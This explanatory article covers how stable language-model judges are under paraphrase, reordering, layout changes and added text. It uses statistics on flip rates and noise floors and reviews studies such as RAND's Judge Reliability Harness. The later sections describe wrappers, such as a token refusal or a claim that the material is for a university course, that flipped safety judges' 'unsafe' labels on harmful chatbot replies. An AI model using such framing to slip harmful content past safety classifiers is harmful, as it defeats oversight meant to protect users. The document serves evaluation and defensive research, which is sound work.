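# How stable language-model judges are under paraphrase, reordering and embedded instructions, and how to harden content against presentation effects

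## What is a language-model judge, and what should not change its verdict?

A language-model judge is a large language model used to evaluate text, for example by grading an exam answer or deciding which of two chatbots explained something better. The judge includes the model's instructions and settings, so the same model with different instructions is a different judge. Its output, called the verdict, can be a score, a label, a preference or a ranking.

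The usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Their strongest judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

### From prompt to verdict

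A program first builds a prompt containing the rubric (the written criteria the judge has to apply), the question or task, the material to be judged and sometimes a reference answer. The model generates a reply, and the program extracts the verdict from it, typically by looking for a number or a letter in an agreed place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template, with labelled slots for the question and the response, and instructions to give some reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

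*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation as a function, R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X, C). A model with parameters θ takes the samples X and a context C, which holds the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples, and produces the evaluation R. The notation separates X from C, but in practice the model usually receives both as one stretch of text. Labels mark where the context ends and the samples begin, but the labels are text too, and a sentence in the samples can look just like a sentence in the context.

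Judging comes in three formats, which differ in how many samples go in at once.

- **Pointwise:** the judge receives one text and scores or labels it. A school essay goes in, and a 4 out of 6 comes out.
- **Pairwise:** the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie. Two chatbots explain inflation, and the judge prefers B.
- **Listwise:** the judge receives several texts and orders them. Five summaries of one article come back ranked from best to worst.

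The right format depends on what the verdict is for. A teacher needs to know how good an essay is, and comparing it with another essay does not show that. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) ties pointwise scoring to rubric-based grading and educational feedback, and pairwise comparison to collecting preferences. Comparing every pair takes many more judgments as systems are added, since ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring needs fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues expected that it could miss small differences and that its scores might drift when someone replaces the judge model.

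Absolute scores from much newer judges can still be nearly useless for telling texts apart. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra rate papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference whose decisions were already known. It measured how often an accepted paper outscored a rejected one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' ratings reached 0.49 and 0.51, while their percentiles for the same papers, which place each paper relative to the others, reached 0.66 and 0.72. So what the program requests and reads from the output is part of the judge, along with the model.

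A reward model, a network trained to output a score directly, is closely related to a prompted judge and can also compare and rank. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a reward model usually gives no explanation and that its criteria come from its training data, whereas the owner of a prompted judge can rewrite the rubric at any time.

### Where judges are used

Language-model judges were first used in benchmarks, which still depend heavily on them wherever no program can check an answer. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, uses GPT-6 Astra as its judge and takes the majority vote of four runs.

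Developers also use judges' preferences to train other models. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists this practice, called learning from AI feedback, among the main applications of pairwise judging. A weakness in the judge does more harm here than in a benchmark, because if a certain tone earns higher scores, training will push the other model towards that tone.

In safety work, the verdict is often only a label. The judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) label material safe or unsafe under a written policy, and a filter can act on such a label without a person seeing the text.

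Paper review is the newest and least settled of these uses. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase one clearly marked AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the organisers deliberately left out scores and recommendations, so the system offered criticism but no verdict in the sense used here. Reviewers do not always follow official policy on AI use. At the ICML 2026 conference, some reviewers worked under a ban on language models, and 22.5% of those who answered a later survey admitted using one anyway, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026).

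### Content, presentation and a small trial

Content means the claims, evidence and reasoning that the verdict should depend on. Presentation is everything that can vary while the content stays the same, including wording, tone, layout, length, order and any surrounding text.

For example, a judge might read a short report of a drug trial in which 12 of 100 patients who took the drug died, compared with 20 of 100 who did not take it. The judge must decide whether the report supports the claim "the drug lowered deaths in this trial". Under its rubric, the answer is "supported" if a smaller share of treated than untreated patients died, and "not supported" otherwise.

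| Version | What the judge receives | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Of 100 treated patients, 12 died. Of 100 untreated patients, 20 died. | Supported |
| Polished | Mortality stood at 12% in the treatment arm (n = 100), compared with 20% in the untreated arm (n = 100). | Supported |
| Reverse order | Of 100 untreated patients, 20 died. Of 100 treated patients, 12 died. | Supported |
| Sentence to the judge | The plain report, followed by a sentence telling the judge which verdict to return. | Supported |
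| Numbers swapped | Of 100 treated patients, 20 died. Of 100 untreated patients, 12 died. | Not supported |

The polished version sounds more like a journal, but it reports the same deaths. The added sentence in the fourth row contains no evidence about any patient, so it counts as presentation, however forcefully it is worded. For that row to be informative, the tester has to write the sentence as an instruction to give the wrong answer, because a judge that returns "supported" when told to may simply have done the arithmetic. The last row is a label-changing control, a small change of content that should change the verdict.

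The size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the content. Polishing replaces most of the words and changes nothing that matters, while the swap reverses the result by exchanging two numerals. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, and add that which changes count depends on the rubric. Rewriting a text in a more formal register is harmless if the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence, but it changes the content if the criterion is tone.

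The correct verdict on the trial depends heavily on the rubric. With only 100 patients in each group, a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance could fairly easily produce a gap of this size. If the rubric required statistical significance, "not supported" would be the correct verdict both for the plain report and after the swap, so comparing the two would no longer work as a control.

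### Two requirements

Let c stand for the content and s for a presentation. Let r(c, s) be the text that results from rendering c in presentation s, and let J be the judge, with its rubric held fixed. Invariance is then the requirement that

J(r(c, s)) = J(r(c, s′))

for every pair of presentations s and s′ that leave the content as it was. In the example, the first four rows must all get the same answer.

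A judge could meet this requirement by returning "supported" to everything, including a shopping list. So there is a companion requirement. If contents c and c′ call for different verdicts, then

J(r(c, s)) ≠ J(r(c′, s)).

This pairing of tests is older than language-model judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a test kit for language software built around "invariance tests" and "directional expectation tests". In an invariance test, changing the city named in a tweet sent to an airline should not alter a program's reading of the tweet's mood. In a directional expectation test, adding an insult at the end should not make that reading more positive. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pattern to judges. Its software paraphrases and reformats an answer, and separately rewrites it so that it clearly breaks the rubric.

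Real judges meet neither requirement perfectly, so researchers measure how often each one holds. Chen and colleagues define S as the probability that the verdict stays the same under a content-preserving edit, and R as the probability that it changes under a content-changing one. A judge that never changes its answer scores S = 1 and R = 0. They also prove that neither number puts any limit on the other, which means that a high S alone cannot tell a good judge from a broken one. (Flip rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that change after a harmless edit, is a cousin of 1 − S; a tester has to compare it with the noise floor, the rate at which the judge contradicts itself on identical input.)

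Their measurements suggest that this danger arises in practice. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and human annotators determined which edits changed the right answer. Across seven judges, each set to an operating point where S was at least 0.90, the averages were S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict through 97.9% of the harmless edits but detected only 9.3% of the meaningful ones, so an invariance test alone would have given it one of the best scores. The judges missed about four in five edits that deleted a hedge, such as changing "may improve" to "improves". All seven are small or inexpensive models, and today's strongest may well do better.

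Even a judge that meets both requirements can be wrong. A judge that has the rubric backwards, for example, would answer "not supported" to the first four rows of the table and "supported" to the fifth. It would be perfectly invariant and perfectly sensitive, but all its verdicts would be wrong. Stability only describes how a judge's verdicts relate to each other, so checking whether they match the facts takes an answer key or a person who knows the answers.

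Real judges can be consistent and still judge poorly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave almost the same verdicts when tests were repeated, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But it favoured one of the two answer positions. Every pair was shown in both orders, so it should have chosen each position 50% of the time, but it chose one about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct labels, it matched the label only 64.5% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes note that a judge that always picked the answer in position A would have a perfect test-retest score.

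Something similar happens with a far stronger model. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra failed every submission in all four runs on one combined pass criterion, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in all four runs for 78.8% of submissions. GPT-6 Astra may have been right to fail them all, but its consistency is not evidence of that, because a judge that failed every submission without reading it would be just as consistent.

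Asking more judges does not settle the matter either. Six AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) rated the same 150 papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95, a borderline reject, to 8.43, close to an accept. They cannot all be right about the standard for acceptance, even if each is consistent. Judges that do agree may share a mistake. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared panels of up to eight models with human reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions and found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

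### When is the content the same?

All of this assumes that someone has already decided which versions have the same content. That decision is easy for the plain and the reversed report, but harder for two true summaries of the same trial, "40% fewer deaths" and "8 percentage points fewer deaths". The death rate was 20% without treatment and 12% with it, so the absolute reduction is 20% − 12% = 8 percentage points, and the relative reduction is (20 − 12) / 20 = 40%.

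Clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as cutting the risk of death by 50% than one described as cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both descriptions can fit the same drug. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* calls this statistical framing. Relative figures, such as the 50%, tend to magnify the perceived effect and reduce understanding, according to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write decision aids for patients.

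This may not be purely an effect of presentation, because the summaries also leave out different information. "40% fewer" fits a fall from 20 deaths per 100 to 12, but also a fall from 5 per 1,000 to 3. "8 points fewer" fits a fall from 20% to 12%, but also one from 98% to 90%. Both summaries can be calculated from the original counts, which can't be recovered from either summary alone. The missing counts don't matter for the claim that the drug lowered deaths, so a judge should return "supported" for either summary. But if the rubric were about whether the benefit was large enough to justify serious side effects, the judge might be right to treat the summaries differently. Anyone who reduces reports to a standard form before judging them (content hardening) also has to decide what information can be left out, since a form that stores only the 40% loses the counts.

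Careful readers disagree about such cases even when no statistics are involved. Chen and colleagues had three annotators check whether edits meant to be harmless left a claim unchanged. The annotators agreed at least 97% of the time on changes of formatting, register and word order, but only 40% of the time on edits meant to elaborate a sentence without widening its claim. Some of the disagreement arose because the model writing the edits added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence never showed. The annotators still disagreed after a filter removed most of these phrases from a new batch of 46 padded sentences. One annotator held that describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence claims about it, and marked 32 of the 46 as changed, while the other two marked almost none. The researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit from their measure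 of invariance, so the 0.945 covers only changes that nearly everyone accepts as harmless.

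## How do you test whether a judge is stable?

A stability test is a controlled experiment in which the tester changes how a text is presented, keeps the judge and its rubric fixed, and counts the verdicts that change. Most of the effort goes into making sure that the new presentation didn't alter the content and that the verdicts would have stayed the same without it.

### The steps of a stress test

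Suppose a judge labels chatbot replies to harmful requests as "safe" or "unsafe", and a tester wants to know whether rewording a reply can change its label from "unsafe" to "safe".

1. Choose seed items with known correct labels. They should include harmless replies, to catch a judge that flags everything.
2. Make a meaning-preserving version of each reply, such as a paraphrase, and a label-changing control, such as the same reply without its usable instructions. Each version should contain one kind of change, so that a flip has one possible cause.
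3. Check the versions, and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning and controls that didn't. It's best to do this before judging, when nobody can be tempted to discard the versions with awkward results.
4. Judge every original and every version with the same model, rubric and settings.
5. Give the judge the identical originals again, to see how often its verdict changes for no reason at all.
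6. Compare each version with its own original, item by item.

The choice of seed items affects the measured flip rate. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of nine frontier models from Meta, deliberately used borderline items. On an unfiltered sample from one of its datasets, most kinds of pushback changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often. A flip rate measured on hard cases therefore overstates the rate for everyday text.

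The exact edits also matter, because "typos" may mean quite different changes in different experiments. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 named edits, most of which produce identical output each time they run with the same settings.

Controls are harder to design for pairwise judging, because the better of two answers may still win after being made slightly worse. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses controls only where the judge reads one answer at a time. It also skips answers that already have the lowest score, since their scores can't fall.

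### Three ways to keep the content the same

The safest method adds text before or after the original and leaves the original unchanged, byte for byte. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with fixed sentences and uses a program to confirm that the reply inside is untouched. If the judge's verdict changes, a bad paraphrase can't be the cause. But the added sentence may introduce new content. A disclaimer only comments on the reply, whereas "this is for a university course" makes a claim that could be true or false, so the paper reports the two kinds separately. The method also can't show what happens when the reply itself is reworded.

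Testers usually have a language model paraphrase the text and then check the result automatically. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded quiz and maths questions with GPT-4.1-mini and discarded versions that shared too many words with the original. The same model then checked whether both versions asked for the same information, and a separate, smaller model checked whether each version logically implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the outcome on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. The remaining 2–8% still matters if the judge's flip rate is also only a few per cent, because some of those flips may be correct responses to a changed question.

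Automatic checks can miss small changes with large consequences. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated on a five-point scale how well sampled rewordings kept the original intent. One rewording changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure", which is a different quantity, yet GPT-5.4 scored no pair low enough to indicate a shift in intent. Tran's checker, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems to ask a different question.

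A checker therefore needs its own controls. Tran also gave the checker edits that were meant to change the content, and it labeled 15% of those as the same, compared with 67% of the edits meant to be harmless. Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, because approving two nearly identical texts doesn't show that a checker works. Using different models for different jobs helps avoid shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues used three separate model families to write, check and judge the edits.

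People can catch changes of meaning that models overlook, as well as wrong labels. When Zhou and colleagues had 100 flips checked by hand, the judge was wrong in 90. In the other ten, the original benchmark had labelled a harmful reply as a refusal. The audit was only partly independent, because one of the two annotators was an author and the other saw only 40 of the 145 items. Human audits are slow, so they usually cover a sample. Annotators can also disagree, as Chen and colleagues' did over lengthened sentences, and they can't see invisible characters that a model receives.

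*Brittlebench* (2026) has a working definition of equivalence that is useful for all three methods. Two versions are equivalent if they have the same expected answer and the edit has not removed or changed any information needed to reach it. I would start by adding material around the intact text, and rewrite the text itself only with both an automatic check and a human audit.

### Counting the flips

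Suppose the test includes 200 harmful replies, and the judge correctly flags 180 of them. After rewording, the judge labels 18 of those 180 "safe" and 6 of the 20 it had missed "unsafe".

| | Unsafe after rewording | Safe after rewording | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Unsafe before** | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| **Safe before** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The flip rate is 18/180 = 10%, because it counts only verdicts that were initially correct. The share of harmful replies caught falls by less, from 90% to 84%, because the judge also catches six replies it had missed, offsetting a third of the flips. Sometimes new correct answers offset almost all the flips. Tran describes an edit that swaps easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", which changed about fifty of each tested model's answers but left every model's accuracy nearly unchanged.

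Could chance explain why 18 verdicts moved one way and only 6 the other? The exact McNemar test looks only at the 24 replies whose verdict changed. If the rewording favoured neither direction, each change would be like a coin toss, and the two-sided p-value would be

p = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)] / 2<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.023,

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 24 changes. A split at least this uneven would happen about 2.3% of the time.

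The test is sensitive because it compares each reply with itself, so differences in difficulty between replies largely cancel. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 coding problems. Two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if they are treated as separate samples, but by 8 if they are compared problem by problem. Also averaging over repeated runs lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

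A tester can use the bootstrap to estimate how large the effect is, which the p-value doesn't show. The tester draws 200 replies at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, calculates the flip rate and the drop in harmful replies caught, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure form its confidence interval. Here the interval is roughly 6% to 14% for the flip rate and about 1 to 11 percentage points for the drop. If each reply has several versions, the tester should draw them together, because five paraphrases of one reply provide less information than one paraphrase of each of five replies.

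Testing many kinds of rewording raises the chance of a false alarm. With nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or about 37%. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, then raising any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. If 0.023 were the smallest of nine p-values, it would become about 0.2, and the tester could no longer claim a clear effect.

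### How noisy is the judge anyway?

The example so far assumes that the judge would give the same verdicts if it read the unchanged replies again. Suppose its noise floor is 4%, so that a second reading of the same 200 replies changes 8 verdicts. On average, half of these changes go in each direction, because both readings use the same input. The rewording changed 24 verdicts, three times as many, so it probably had a real effect.

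If the floor is 12%, a second reading also changes 24 verdicts. The rewording then caused no extra changes, and the 10% flip rate is not good evidence that wording matters. The split of 18 changes one way and 6 the other is still odd, since noise alone should produce about 12 each way. Perhaps the rewording tilted the judge towards "safe" without making it less consistent. To find out, the tester could have the judge read both versions several times and compare the majority verdicts.

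The two percentages also have different denominators. The floor in this example covers all 200 replies, while the flip rate covers only the 180 that the judge got right at first. A 12% floor means about 12 flips among those 180, or 6.7%. This is the figure to compare with 10%, and it lies inside the bootstrap interval. With a 4% floor, the corresponding figure is 2.2%, well below the interval.

Published noise floors need similar care. Zhou and colleagues have each judge read every original reply three times and count the replies that don't get the same verdict each time. For yes/no verdicts, this gives a figure 1.5 times as high, on average, as comparing two readings. One of their judges, DeepSeek-Chat, had a floor of 4.8%, higher than any of its flip rates, so they drew no conclusion about how it responds to style. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini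 compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict. But the order of the answers varied at random between trials, so this figure includes position bias as well as noise. *JudgeSense* (2026), which rewords the judge's instructions, also warns against confusing noise with sensitivity to wording.

Much of the noise comes from the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Testers can't always lower the temperature, because some reasoning models, including GPT-5.4,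 don't accept arbitrary values. They then have to measure the noise and accept it.

Hassell and colleagues report noise, flips and controls together for fairly recent judges. The figures below are from the runs in which the model Kimi K3 wrote the altered versions. Some of the harmless changes were to the judge's prompt or rubric rather than the answer.

| Task | Judge | Flips on identical input | Flips after harmless changes | Deliberate errors noticed |
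|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations, scored 1–10 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| Search answers, pairwise | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2% | 10.5% | – |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.6% | 8.1% | – |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 13.8% | – |
| Maths answers, right or wrong | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
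| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

Gemma 3 4B, by far the smallest of the three, looks like the most stable judge of conversations, but it also detected the fewest deliberate errors. On search answers, it almost always gave the same verdict for identical input, yet harmless changes to the input altered 13.8% of its verdicts. Repeating the same prompt would have missed both problems.

The results also depend on which model writes the versions. When Qwen 3.8 Max replaced Kimi K3, the flip rates after harmless changes moved by only 0.5 points on average, but the share of errors that judges noticed moved by 7.5 points. This may be because the errors in one model's controls are more obvious than those in the other's.

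### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, released the Judge Reliability Harness in March 2026. It is free software that turns a small set of labelled texts into a series of tests for any judge. In their experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote most of the altered texts and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. A person could then accept, edit or reject each one.

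The software includes the following tests:

- a label flip, in which the text now clearly breaks the rubric or deserves the opposite label
- three layout changes: blank lines between paragraphs, extra spaces within lines, and indentation
- a paraphrase
- a longer and a shorter version with the same facts
- repeats of the identical text
- for graded scales, new texts written to deserve each possible score
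- for records of AI agents at work, edits that introduce a violation of the rubric and edits that make the agent comply with it.

The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They worked on four benchmarks, though not every test used all four. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, AgentHarm covers agents given harmful tasks, and PERSUADE consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning often contradicted its score.

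The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over the four judges. The layout row also averages the three layout tests.

| Test | PERSUADE (1–6) | HarmBench (yes/no) | FORTRESS (yes/no) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identical text | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changes | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
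| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Label flip | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| New texts for each score | 68.0% | – | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes hurt judges more than paraphrase does. That is true on PERSUADE and HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrase hurt more, lowering scores by about 26 points. On the PERSUADE essays, the judges did no better with identical text (top row) than with altered layout, so the low layout scores there may have nothing to do with layout. HarmBench is the best evidence for the claim, with a drop of about 13 points from identical text to altered layout.

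These scores also mix stability with accuracy, because they measure agreement with the expected label rather than with the judge's own earlier verdict. A judge that always gave essays one point too many would score zero on every layout test, even if its verdicts never changed. A flip rate avoids this by measuring how often initially correct verdicts change.

The judges did much worse on essays than on the other tasks. Averaged over all the tests, they scored 37–53% on PERSUADE, compared with 61–74% on HarmBench and 63–79% on FORTRESS. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. A random guess is right one time in six on the essay scale but half the time on a yes/no question. Near misses also count as failures, and GPT-4o's scores for paraphrased essays were off by only 0.6 points on average. But Hassell and colleagues also found more flips on a graded scale than on right-or-wrong maths answers,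 even though they allowed a one-point difference on the scale. Judges seem less stable on graded scales, although in both studies the tasks differed as well as the scales.

On AgentHarm, each test had 16 records. Three judges each caught 14 of the 16 introduced violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. When the edits made the agent comply, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 12 records and the other three judges each accepted 15. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records with violations before the test could run, but accepted the altered texts for the other three benchmarks unedited.

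The main weakness is the small number of items. Dev and colleagues report ten per test for the first three benchmarks, though HarmBench scores such as 53.33% can't come from ten items and suggest fifteen. If a judge passes four of ten items, the 95% interval for its true pass rate runs from roughly 17% to 69%. Even a judge with no failures in ten could plausibly fail a quarter of the time. An exact McNemar test can't reach p < 0.05 unless at least six of the ten verdicts change in the same direction. Averaging over four judges helps less than it might seem, because they all read the same few texts.

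Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on both safety benchmarks and came a close second on the essays, at about a twentieth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost per percentage point of accuracy. I wouldn't choose a judge based on so few items. Dev and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the harness is more useful as a tool to run on a few hundred of your own items.

### Are unstable verdicts more likely to be wrong?

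A flip rate describes the judge overall, but someone acting on a single verdict wants to know whether that verdict is wrong. It seems sensible to trust a verdict less if it changes when the answers swap places.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested a version of this idea in October. Five open models, including Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 30B, compared pairs of answers whose correct ranking was known. Each model judged every pair six times, once for each combination of two answer orders and three rubrics, giving 30 judgments per pair across the five models. One rubric was standard, another was stricter about errors, and the third required the judge to check the evidence first. The stricter rubric may sometimes call for a different verdict, so not every change in verdict is a fault.

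From these judgments they calculated a risk score for the majority verdict in the original condition, without using the correct answers. It combines three signals: how close the panel is to an even split (U), how uncertain each judge is or how far it departs from what the others would predict (C), and how much the preference shifts between conditions (S). Each signal is converted to a percentile z between 0 and 1, and the score is

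risk = 1 − [(1 − z<sub>U</sub>)(1 − z<sub>C</sub>)(1 − z<sub>S</sub>)]<sup>1/3</sup>.

One very high signal is enough to raise the risk score. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, a larger set that varied only the answer order, all the judges preferred one answer and the human rater preferred the other. The uncertainty and mismatch signals were unremarkable, but the preference was extremely sensitive to order, and the risk score was 0.967.

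The score helps to find errors. On 419 pairs from LLMBar, the majority verdict was wrong 37.1% of the time overall and still wrong 23.8% of the time in the half with the lowest risk. On 200 pairs from LLMEval², the figures were 21.0% and 16.0%. A wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a right one in about 65% of comparisons on LLMBar and 63% on LLMEval², where guessing would give 50%. The best simpler measures, which ignored the altered conditions, reached 64% and 60%. These small differences are uncertain because each trial held back only 83 and 40 pairs for testing.

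Ba and colleagues didn't test sensitivity to the conditions on its own, so its separate contribution is unknown. On the three benchmarks with altered conditions, the combined score beat the best simpler measure by 1.4 to 2.9 points. On the two without them, where the score used only the other signals, the margin was 0.4 and 0.7 points. This indirectly suggests that instability carries some information about error, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and none of the five judges tested under all six conditions is close to today's strongest models.

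*Jagged Judges* examined which verdicts change when someone argues with the judge. Verdicts that changed on repetition or when two arguments swapped places were more likely to change under argument, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.37. The size of the majority among the nine models, each asked once, was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.59. Asking several different models may therefore be more useful than asking the same one again when deciding which verdicts a person should review.

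## Does rewording or restyling the judged text change the verdict?

Rewording or restyling the judged text can change the verdict, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge and the task. The same added sentence changed a fifth of one judge's correct verdicts and almost none of another's. The experiments below use changes that a writer can make without repeatedly testing them on the judge, such as a more polished tone, a longer explanation or an apology.

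### Adding text around an unchanged reply

Zhou and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence, because they made fixed additions, called wrappers, to replies without changing the replies themselves. They took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots. Half were harmful and half were refusals. Six wrappers made harmful replies sound safer, and three made refusals sound dangerous.

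Eight judges labelled the replies: a simple program that looks for refusal phrases, two GPT-4o-mini judges with different rubrics, three other general chat models, and two guard models, which are trained specifically to filter unsafe text.

The table gives flip rates for the seven language-model judges. The tone-only wrappers just add comments about the reply. In the second-to-last column, a preface is added describing the material as being for a university course. In the last column, the reply first declines the request and then presents the unchanged harmful text as a hypothetical.

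| Judge | Noise floor | Highest rate for a tone-only wrapper | Course framing | Token refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 0.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12.3% | 8.3% |
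| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The token refusal flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts, while only two verdicts moved the other way. The course framing flipped 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct "unsafe" verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's, so the two weaknesses hardly overlap. A guard model can resist all nine wrappers, since none of them moved gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beyond its noise floor.

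Asking the judge again doesn't fix the problem. Taking the majority of three readings lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4's mistakes were even more consistent, with 11.9% of verdicts flipping on all three readings under the course framing.

Some wrappers helped judges catch harmful replies, the opposite of their intended effect. A disclaimer and a passage imitating careful reasoning about safety each led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch ten harmful replies it had previously missed, and neither caused any new misses. A moralising ending led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 harmful replies it had previously missed.

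Flip rates also varied by topic. The token refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of its 17 correct verdicts on malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. They didn't test this separately, and with only 17 verdicts, the true flip rate for malware and hacking could be well above 10%.

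### Do the added words change the message?

The judge may be right to react to some of these wrappers. A reply that opens with a refusal asserts something that the original did not, and material for a supervised course may be more acceptable than the same material sent to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues therefore report wrappers that add claims, such as the course framing, separately from those that change only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a lecture about danger. Tone-only wrappers leave the reply and its stated purpose unchanged, so if they change verdicts, tone itself must be having an effect.

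Tone-only wrappers change a small share of verdicts. Together, they flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, four to five times those judges' noise floors. For every other language-model judge, the share was at most 0.6%. Claim-adding wrappers flipped about three times as many verdicts as tone-only wrappers did for the two most affected judges, 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4.

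The evidence for individual tone-only wrappers is weaker. Adding a reflection on the ethics of the request changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, while repeating the original changed none of them. But across all the harmful replies, 14 verdicts moved towards "safe" and 5 towards "unsafe", which could be chance. After correction for the number of wrappers tested, no tone-only wrapper pushed any judge significantly towards the wrong label.

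Whether the larger effects, which came from edits that add claims, count as mistakes depends partly on the rubric. GPT-4o-mini's general rubric stated that a refusal followed by operational detail is still unsafe, so those flips are clearly mistakes. Llama Guard 4 ran in its own standard format without that rubric, so it had no instruction to disregard a stated purpose. Its verdicts are still hard to defend, because an unverified sentence about a course does not make harmful instructions less usable.

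### The same model with a different rubric

The two GPT-4o-mini judges read the same replies with the same wrappers at temperature 0. Changing only the rubric reduced the flip rate for the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%, so neither the replies nor the model alone can explain the weakness.

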